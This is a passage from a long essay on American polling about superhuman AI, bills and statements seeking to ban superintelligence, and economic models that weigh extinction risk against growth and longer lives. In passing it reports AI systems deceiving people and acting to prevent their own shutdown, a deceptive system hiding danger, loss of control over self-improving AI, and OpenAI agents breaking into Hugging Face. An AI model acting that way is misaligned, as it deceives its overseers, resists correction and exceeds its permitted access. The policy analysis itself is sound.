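Support for superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's US survey is 5%, 16% or 50%, depending on what counts as support. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that only 5% support fast, unregulated development, which is the share who chose "as quickly as possible". Adding those who are content with normal business processes brings the figure to 16%. Adding the 34% who want proof of safety first, but have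 not rejected superhuman AI, brings it to 50%.

Poll results also change when people can say they are not sure. Pew Research Center offered that option, and 16% chose it. In the AP-NORC poll, where the three answers about speed add up to 99%, more people said the pace was about right or too slow, but almost the same share said it was too fast. The polls were seven or eight months apart, so events may explain part of the difference. Still, the majority who find the pace too fast seem fairly sure of their view, and the minority who are content with it seem less sure.

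The choice Fox News offered was lopsided, because hardly anyone is against managing risks. It also forced voters who wanted both caution and a lead over China to pick one. AP-NORC asked about each aim separately, and about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so many people evidently want both.

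CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The poll was about AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that they oppose a ban on superintelligence. Someone could consistently want slower progress on chatbots and want superintelligence never to be built.

Answers also depend on whether people are asked about society or about themselves. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. These views are compatible, since a student may be glad of help with his essays and still worry about a country where nobody learns to write. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence of what people want for society.

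None of these questions lets people choose a different kind of AI. In Arab News' *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Daron Acemoglu complains that almost nobody asks what AI is for. He wants systems that help nurses and electricians do more rather than imitate them. He also thinks whether a technology is desirable depends on who controls it. Someone who agrees with him might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast when they actually object to the kind of AI being built.

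### Whether the well informed want it

Bryson Gillette asked respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those who got at least 12 right, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. This looks like evidence that people become more cautious as they learn more.

However, the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who knew that it can do these things scored higher and had more reason to worry, so the choice of questions may explain part of the pattern. Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Of those who were bought in, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of those who were not said they had basic knowledge or none.

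People who work in AI and machine learning were the most likely of any group to support unrestricted development, at 52%. The sample of 2,000 can't have included many of them, so the figure is rough. They could support several approaches, and they supported slow, heavily regulated development most.

Not all AI workers are researchers, and researchers' views are more divided than the public's. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The researchers disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, believes nobody should build machines smarter than people. He concedes that few people in the field share this view, but thinks most other people would find it sane (*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, 2024).

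Researchers know more than the public about how such systems might behave, and that knowledge should count for a lot in judging whether the systems are safe, but for less in judging whether they are desirable. A nuclear engineer can tell a town how likely a reactor is to leak, but she has no special knowledge of how much risk the town should accept for cheaper electricity.

A better way to find out what informed people want is to brief them before asking. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) does this in a questionnaire on AI that cites research on economic growth and describes deliberate misuse, such as fake videos and the theft of private data. But whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the result. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Many researchers may think so, but respondents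 might have been calmer if they had read instead that many others expect a slow transition.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone could therefore sign the Statement and still accept broadly superhuman AI that falls short of that description.

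The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 letter acknowledging the risk of extinction, called the Statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The Statement's website has since counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Statement does not demand a permanent ban, as the title of Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* indicates.

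A scientific consensus would be hard to establish, partly because "will be done safely" is a prediction about how people will behave. An AI researcher can say whether a method of control works in tests, but not whether a company that is falling behind its competitors will use it. Many of the scientists who know most also work for companies that would profit from a consensus that development will be safe. A government might appoint a panel in which most members have no such stake, have it publish its tests in advance, and let dissenting members explain their reasons.

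Even a good panel might never get the evidence it needed, because a system with the wrong goal may still do well in tests. The condition would then amount to a permanent ban, although supporters could fairly reply that nobody should build a system that can't be shown to be safe.

Public support might be easier to win than it seems. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% of American adults who were waiting for confirmation would join the 16% already in favour, bringing support to half. It would reach about two-thirds if the 16% whom Bryson Gillette calls ambiguous joined them. The 30% who said "never" would still be opposed. Whether the condition can ever be met therefore depends a lot on what "strong" means. A simple majority might be within reach, but a three-quarters requirement could not be met unless some of the firmest opponents changed their minds.

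This arithmetic depends on people believing the scientists, but about one in five respondents said they trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. It also depends on people making up their own minds, and companies would have a strong incentive to sway them with advertising, perhaps using something like the super-persuader that Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

The Statement doesn't specify who should decide that its conditions have been met, and polls don't settle the question. Bryson Gillette's respondents put international scientific organisations first and technology companies fourth. Fox News found voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with only 11% choosing the president. In practice, a legislature or governments acting under a treaty would have to lift a legal prohibition, since scientists and opinion polls can't.

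### Proposals to ban such systems

Aguirre gives the fullest argument for not building superhuman general-purpose AI. He argues that companies may be a few years from building it and that its risks range from huge disruption to human extinction. He says less capable systems can provide nearly all the benefits people really want, and that many of the extra benefits of superhuman AI would come with large dangers. Less capable systems would be disruptive too, but governments could probably manage them. He also thinks governments could enforce a limit.

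His argument depends largely on his claim about benefits, because a ban would sacrifice little if narrower systems can deliver most of the cures. He only has to show that the extra gain from superhuman AI isn't worth the extra risk, not that such AI would be a disaster.

His limit would apply to the computation used to train a neural network and to the speed at which it runs. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations. By a very rough estimate, a human brain performs up to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and 30 years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain reaches a similar total by the age of 30:

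$$10^{16} \times 9.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 10^{25}$$

Aguirre suggests that this number may mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. The match may well be a coincidence, given how uncertain the estimate for the brain is.

Inspectors can measure computation, but it is only a rough guide to ability. As Aguirre recognises, better algorithms also make systems more capable, so a fixed limit on computation would allow more powerful systems every year unless regulators kept lowering it. He also set his limit a little above the best systems of early 2024, and companies have since built much more capable ones. His argument could support a new limit, but each delay means that limit would allow more powerful systems.

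He mentions two precedents, human cloning and advanced bioweapons, which most countries chose not to pursue. These were much easier to give up because neither offered anything like the profits that Russell expects from general-purpose AI.

By September 2026, some advocates wanted governments to act at once. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot", an accident that alarms people without destroying them. On the day his article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

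The bill's definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Aguirre thought in 2024 that GPT-4 and its rivals had already matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks, so the summary's wording, read literally, could cover products that millions of people use. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a higher threshold, systems superior to humans in most domains, which is close to broadly superhuman AI.

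A voter can oppose AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything without endorsing this bill. The bill is also permanent, which goes further than the Statement, and only 30% of adults in the 2025 survey said "never".

Support for a ban can be as uninformed as support for the technology. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that a lasting ban needs lasting public support, and they look for ways to create it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had proposed using AI accidents to build that support. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies would dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a large one might come too late, and that a deceptive system might give no warning. They would rather rely on workers' anger at losing their jobs. In the short run, that could mean letting automation speed up and opposing policies that soften its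 effects.

They admit that this is ethically dubious and might fail if the public found out. A ban that campaigners won this way would have popular support, but workers might feel very differently about it if they knew that some of its supporters had helped make their lives worse.

### Slowing down, and the refusal to

Other proposals would change the speed of development without settling where it should end. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

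Such steps might give the public more time to decide, but a slower pace doesn't mean that anybody has asked the public. Companies that set the pace among themselves could also change it without anyone else's agreement.

Some of their employees want more, and several signed a statement supporting the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These are the views of people who chose to sign, so they don't show what most of their colleagues think.

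President Trump has refused to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. The Pulse of NH reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", though he also had technology leaders sign a voluntary agreement to police themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

Popular support and legitimate approval are different here. Trump was elected, and a president may make unpopular decisions. But voters chose him for many reasons, so his victory does not prove that they want superintelligence, nor does the AP-NORC figure prove that they want a ban.

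In November 2026, calls for a ban became more urgent. According to Common Dreams, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and said the industry should stop assuming superintelligence is inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Sanders asked "the new Democratic majority" to do the same. A new majority might improve the bill's chances, which were poor while Republicans controlled Congress, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

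The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian wants democratic governments, not the industry, to set the agenda. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming, and that the danger is the people who control the technology. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build and would not reduce those people's power.

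### Consent when rivals build anyway

Trump's argument about China threatens the case for asking Americans for their consent, as well as the proposals for a ban. If China will build superintelligence whatever Americans decide, their refusal can't stop it from being built and can only affect who has it first.

The strength of this objection depends on what people fear. Building superintelligence first may give the United States some protection against a hostile government that controls its own. But if nobody can control such a system, an American one threatens Americans as much as a Chinese one does, and a race leaves less time to make either safe. The 61% of voters who expect people to keep little or no control therefore have less reason to be reassured by an American lead.

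The objection also depends on China's decision being fixed. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column in the Irish Times, reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the race between the US and China largely explains why the US government doesn't restrain its companies. China's government may be reasoning the same way. If each country is building superintelligence mainly because the other is, both could be better off agreeing not to build it.

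Whether such an agreement would last depends on what each government wants most. If both would rather nobody had superintelligence, each needs only to be confident that the other is keeping its word. If each would most like to be the only one with it, both have a reason to cheat, and the agreement needs inspections that would catch cheating in time. Limits on computation are attractive here because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips, but a secret project would need fewer chips as algorithms improve.

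Sanders and Casar would have American policy pursue both international agreements and export controls. These may conflict, since a country that can't buy chips may suspect that its rival wants to win the race rather than end it. The columnist in The Irish Times favours a US-China treaty but expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics of a global pause that China is worried too and that giving up on diplomacy early is "a loser attitude". He may be right about China, but its worry won't be enough to produce a treaty.

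The argument about rivals is a good reason to seek an agreement. It justifies going ahead without one only if no agreement can be reached and coming second would be worse than the risk of building. Even then, consent would still matter, because Americans could decide who owns the systems, how the gains are shared and which decisions stay with people.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also leave out most of the people it affected. The girl in Azerbaijan would share the risk if both governments decided to build superintelligence, and she would miss out on any cures it might have produced if both decided not to. The columnist argues that everyone has a right to join debates about dangerous technologies because a democracy is a shared political project, but the girl isn't part of that project in either country. The closest she comes to having a say is through her government's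 single vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding.

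## How to weigh uncertain future systems against present harms

A government that takes both present and future AI seriously has to divide a limited number of inspectors, researchers and days in parliament between them. Economists usually compare such options by expected value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size and by the share of it that an action would prevent.

Suppose a health ministry can spend its budget on correcting hospital software like the program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which will certainly save 100 lives. It could instead pay for research on controlling superhuman AI. Say there is a 5% chance that such AI will kill all 8 billion people, and the research would cut that chance by a millionth of its size. The expected saving is

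$$0.05 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 400 \text{ lives}$$

On these invented numbers the research wins by four to one, although the chance that it makes any difference is one in 20 million.

Counting people who do not exist yet makes the result more extreme. In 2013, Bostrom claimed that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This is true only if the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, or more than a million for everyone now alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy.

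### Objections to adding up expected losses

If there is no limit to how large a possible loss can be, it can outweigh any improbability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a man an astronomical reward for his wallet. The man is almost sure that the mugger is lying, but he hands over the wallet because the promised reward is large enough to make up for his doubt.

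Ignoring all small probabilities would also be a mistake. The chance that one loose bolt will bring down a particular flight is tiny, but airlines are right to check bolts because they make millions of flights. Many experts also don't think the probability of an AI disaster is tiny. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. The tiny probability in the ministry's calculation is the chance that its research will prevent one. So the objection is strong against small projects with minute effects, but much weaker against something such as a treaty that might halve the risk.

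Expected-value calculations leave out who owes what to whom. A hospital whose software has wrongly passed over a sick woman can't refuse to treat her because the money would do more good in AI safety research. She has a claim against that hospital, and the size of someone else's possible loss doesn't cancel it. But her claim is little help to a research council deciding how to divide its grants. People whom future systems endanger may also have claims, because they can object to engineers who risk their lives even before anything has gone wrong.

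The last factor in the multiplication, how much the action helps, is the easiest to overestimate. An official who makes a hospital change what its software predicts can check a year later whether more Black patients are getting extra care, but one who funds research on a system nobody has built may never find out whether the research helped. The research might also do harm, such as by making companies confident enough to build the system sooner. When nobody can tell whether the effect is plus or minus one in 20 million, multiplying it by 8 billion only makes the uncertainty larger.

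### Acting now or waiting

A government can also wait to act on future systems until it knows more about them. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value, and it can be a good reason to wait. Whether it is reason enough depends on what the government might no longer be able to do if it waits.

Early action costs *c*, whether or not a harmful system ever arrives. The system arrives with probability *p*. If the government has waited until then, it is too late with probability *q*, and society loses *D*. Otherwise late action still works but costs *k* times as much as early action. A government that waited therefore faces an expected bill of *qD* + (1 − *q*)*kc* when the system arrives. Early action saves society that bill with probability *e*, and if early action fails, society is no better protected than if the government had waited. So the government should act now if

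$$c < p \cdot e \cdot \big(qD + (1-q)kc\big)$$

The numbers in the table are invented. In all three cases, *c* is 5, *p* is 0.3, *D* is 100 and *k* is 3.

| Case | *q* | *e* | Right side | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may become too late, and early action works | 0.2 | 1 | 9.6 | Act now |
| It never becomes too late | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | Wait |
| It may become too late, but early action works only half the time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.8 | Wait |

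In the first case, the expected loss is 32, with 20 from the chance of being too late and 12 from late action. Multiplying this by the 30% chance of incurring it gives 9.6.

If acting later is certain to work, waiting has the lower expected cost. Acting now costs 5. Acting later costs 15, but there is a 70% chance that no action will be needed, so the expected cost of waiting is 4.5. The difference of 0.5 is the option value of waiting. The size of the disaster, *D*, doesn't affect this comparison, so under this assumption even an enormous threat is no reason to act now.

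Even a small risk of irreversible harm can change the conclusion. If the other numbers stay as in the first case, a 2% chance that waiting would make it too late to act is enough to justify acting now.

The third case has the same threat and danger of delay but a less effective remedy, because a rule that parliament writes too early may cover the wrong kind of system. Early action is worth taking in this case only if it works at least 52% of the time. But a large enough *D* would justify even a very unreliable remedy, which is the same problem as in Pascal's mugging.

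The formula leaves out the people whom AI harms today. If the 5 would otherwise go to correcting hospital software, early action gives up the good that the correction would have done. If the correction would prevent 12 units of harm, the ministry should correct the software first, even in the case where early action looked worthwhile. Some measures avoid this choice. Making firms justify their software's predictions would help with both present harms and future systems, so at most part of its cost counts as preparing for the future.

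Anyone who appeals to option value has to specify whether they mean a government waiting to regulate or a company waiting to build. Either can still act later, unless by then it is too late for the government to regulate. The published models are mainly about how long to wait before building or using the technology.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should go on using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. (Jones, an economist at Stanford, says that he made up the 1%.)

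Usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should continue. But a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. Once it is worth ten times annual consumption, they should stop, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

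How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. The society should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, and the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the 12% loss from that risk exceeds the 10% gain, so the society shouldn't start at all, even if γ is 1.

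In a second model, society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk that Jones calculates society should accept. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Halving the death rate doubles average lifespan to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
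|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years add to a person's total wellbeing despite that limit.

These limits come from models in which society can do nothing to make AI safer. Jones points out that it may be better to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to include such progress, and its results, corrected in 2025 for a coding error, include some cases where pausing is the best choice. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The risk to each individual is the same, but many people think extinction is worse because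 nobody would be left to rebuild.

### What discounting does to future lives

Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 19 lives a century from now, or more than two million lives 500 years from now. One reason to discount is that people may not live to enjoy a benefit. Caring less about something merely because it happens later is harder to justify, and the economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible in 1928. Longtermists agree, and they expect far more people to live in the future than are alive now.

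In Jones's model, longtermists, who discount the future less, should accept less risk from AI if it brings only wealth, but more if it also halves the death rate. With γ at 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the limit approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

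This is because the model keeps the birth rate constant. If fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and nearly all of those extra lives count if the future is barely discounted. Jones gives a simpler example with the same number of births every year. If everyone lives twice as long, the population doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

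The 91% figure assumes that the only alternative to taking the risk now is never having the technology. A longtermist would normally want to wait a century to make the technology safer, because a century is a small part of the future they care about. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

### Learning before adopting

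The disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is less final. A new technology can spread through the whole economy and improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to give it up. Schools are one of their examples, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them, even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning.

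In one numerical illustration, a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, so by Bayes' rule the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and in the others as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

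Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

When a technology could do great damage, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it. If the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

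Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. In the model, a different tax for each sector would correct this. A government that can't set such taxes could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster looks low enough. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how people will learn about the dangers and can't rely on companies to report their beliefs honestly. The policy with the best guaranteed result can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experimentation.

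Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Slow adoption would look much worse without this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument is even stronger if adoption is reversible.

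Either assumption could be right, depending on the danger. Nobody can find out what chatbots do to pupils unless some pupils use them, so a trial in 50 schools that can end after a year is a good idea on almost any view. The same argument does not justify trying out a system that might kill everyone.

### When people die waiting

Another drawback of a 40-year wait is that many people now alive would die before it ended. These deaths are central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

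He starts by assuming that the average person has 40 years left. Successful superintelligence would end ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone instead, building it at once increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

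But averages don't show who bears the loss. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 96.9% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 43, but hardly anyone would call it an improvement. He doesn't present the 97% as a policy, and his later models include more of what people care about.

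In those models, developers can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds optimal if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
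| The future is discounted at 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less to a life's value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits in the first row end when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, which is the best time to launch under the model. Another year of research would lower that risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two percentage points.

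Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once developers have a system with the full abilities of AGI, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. He expects this progress to slow after a year or so. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Tests during the pause would help to decide when to launch. In one of his scenarios, the tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delay the average launch by a year and a half.

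Much of the case for hurrying depends on assuming rapid progress. The pause would also come just when competitors had most to gain by ignoring it. Bostrom is fairly favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take precautions, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended.

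His timing doesn't suit everyone equally, and giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor generally favours an earlier launch. Häggström objects that many people care about more than how long they live, including what happens to later generations. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, most Americans wanted either proof of safety first or no superhuman AI at all. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

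In 2013, Bostrom used expected value to argue that even the smallest reduction in extinction risk is enormously valuable, because he counted everyone who might ever live. His 2026 models also use expected value, but they support accepting large risks because they count only people who are alive now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, because individuals grow old and die whether or not anyone builds AI, while humanity can go on without them.

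### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what they assume AI would bring and what society would gain by waiting.

| | Jones | Acemoglu and Lensman | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of AI | 10% growth or more, and in some versions longer lives | Slightly faster growth | Lives of about 1,400 years |
| What may go wrong | Everyone dies | Lasting damage in sectors that can't go back | Everyone dies |
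| What waiting achieves | Nothing | Evidence about whether the danger is real | A safer system |
| What waiting costs | Lost growth | Lost growth | Lost years of good life, as 2.5% of people die each year |

Bostrom's limit of 97% is far above the few percent in some of Jones's results, largely because Bostrom assumes that AI would lead to medicine that extends life much more. When Jones assumes that AI doubles the length of life, his limit rises to between 27% and 30% for the higher values of γ. Bostrom assumes a 35-fold increase in remaining life.

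Acemoglu and Lensman can recommend a wait of 40 years because waiting doesn't shorten anyone's life in their model. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 63% of people now alive would die in those 40 years. Their model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the 4% discount rate, so it can't represent the 10% growth that Jones considers. Someone could consistently accept their advice to wait for chatbots in schools and reject it for a system that could cure ageing.

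Better evidence about medicine could settle more of the disagreement than better mathematics. If narrower AI could extend lives, as Aguirre's argument for a ban suggests, people could wait longer for superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts this. In one of his scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if the death rate has already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence. With a lower discount rate as well, it is almost 15 years.

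None of these models includes job applicants rejected by biased software or patients overlooked by a hospital. They can help a government decide how quickly it wants more powerful AI, but a health ministry can't use them to divide its budget between correcting software and preparing for superintelligence. The ministry would first have to pay what it owes to people it has already harmed. To divide the rest, it would need to know the probability that waiting will be too late and the probability that acting early will work. It can't get either probability from an estimate of the possible loss, however large.

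## What can be known about systems that do not yet exist

The chance that a government will act too late depends on how future machines will behave and when they will arrive. In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann warned ethicists against treating such machines as if they already existed. He wrote mainly about nanotechnology, which enthusiasts expected to bring endless life and brains linked to computers, but he took some of his examples from AI.

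### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises arguments that start with a technology somebody might develop and conclude that we must attend to its consequences now. Partway through, the writer stops treating the technology as hypothetical, and readers end up preparing for something they had little reason to expect.

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He considers it legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He rejects the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can end ageing within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The shortened version turns a question about a treatment that may never exist into a duty to fund research now, however unlikely it is to succeed.

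He contrasts this with global warming, where people asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than assuming that the Netherlands would soon be under water and debating the ethics of life there. Those questions are about the present, and the answers determine how seriously to take the "if".

When people extrapolate a trend, they can easily forget that the forecast holds only if the trend continues. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals. According to the minutes, the rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and at a similar rate of progress it might match natural speech by 2020. It is hard to see where that date came from. At Nordmann's count of eight bits a letter, speech at 160 words a minute is about 7,700 bits a minute. The devices would reach that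 rate in 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, or in about 2810 if it kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year.

Two data points can't tell anyone which curve they are on. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak clearly communicate at 62 words a minute. So 2020 was too early, but the straight line was wrong by centuries. (The implant decodes attempts to speak rather than thoughts, and Nordmann was right to insist on that difference.)

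A natural reply to Nordmann is that improbability is a poor reason to stop thinking about something, since an unlikely disaster may deserve more preparation than a likely nuisance. If ethicists wait until a technology is credible, scientists and investors may already have made the important choices. How likely a technology is also depends partly on whether people decide to pursue it.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants ethicists to ignore remote possibilities. But it doesn't justify presenting those possibilities as certain, because people can prepare for an unlikely flood without claiming that it will happen.

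Nordmann also objected to Bostrom's 2006 remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well turn out false. Nordmann took him to be treating ignorance as if it made both outcomes equally likely. That would be a mistake, but Bostrom only asked readers to consider the possibility, and 20 years later his request looks reasonable. Nordmann's examples of premature worry included the idea of changing criminal law to deal with machines that act on their own. The question of who is responsible for such an act stopped being hypothetical when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

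### Keeping the condition in the long-run claim

The long-run claim can go wrong in the same way. Step 1 is that companies will *probably* build broadly superhuman AI *unless* society chooses otherwise, and step 2 describes the effects such AI would have. Someone who remembers only step 2 may conclude that parliament should set aside the question of hiring software because superhuman recruiters are coming. That conclusion assumes superhuman AI is certain to arrive, which none of the steps establishes.

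One safeguard against wrong predictions is to ask how much harm a proposal would do if the predicted systems were never built. Requiring developers to report dangerous test results would create some unnecessary paperwork, but closing medical schools because machines are expected to replace doctors would eventually leave a country with too few doctors.

As another safeguard, Nordmann suggests asking "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" instead of what the future will bring. He calls this "vision assessment", a term he borrows from the philosopher Armin Grunwald. It means asking how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem people actually have, and what it requires of them today.

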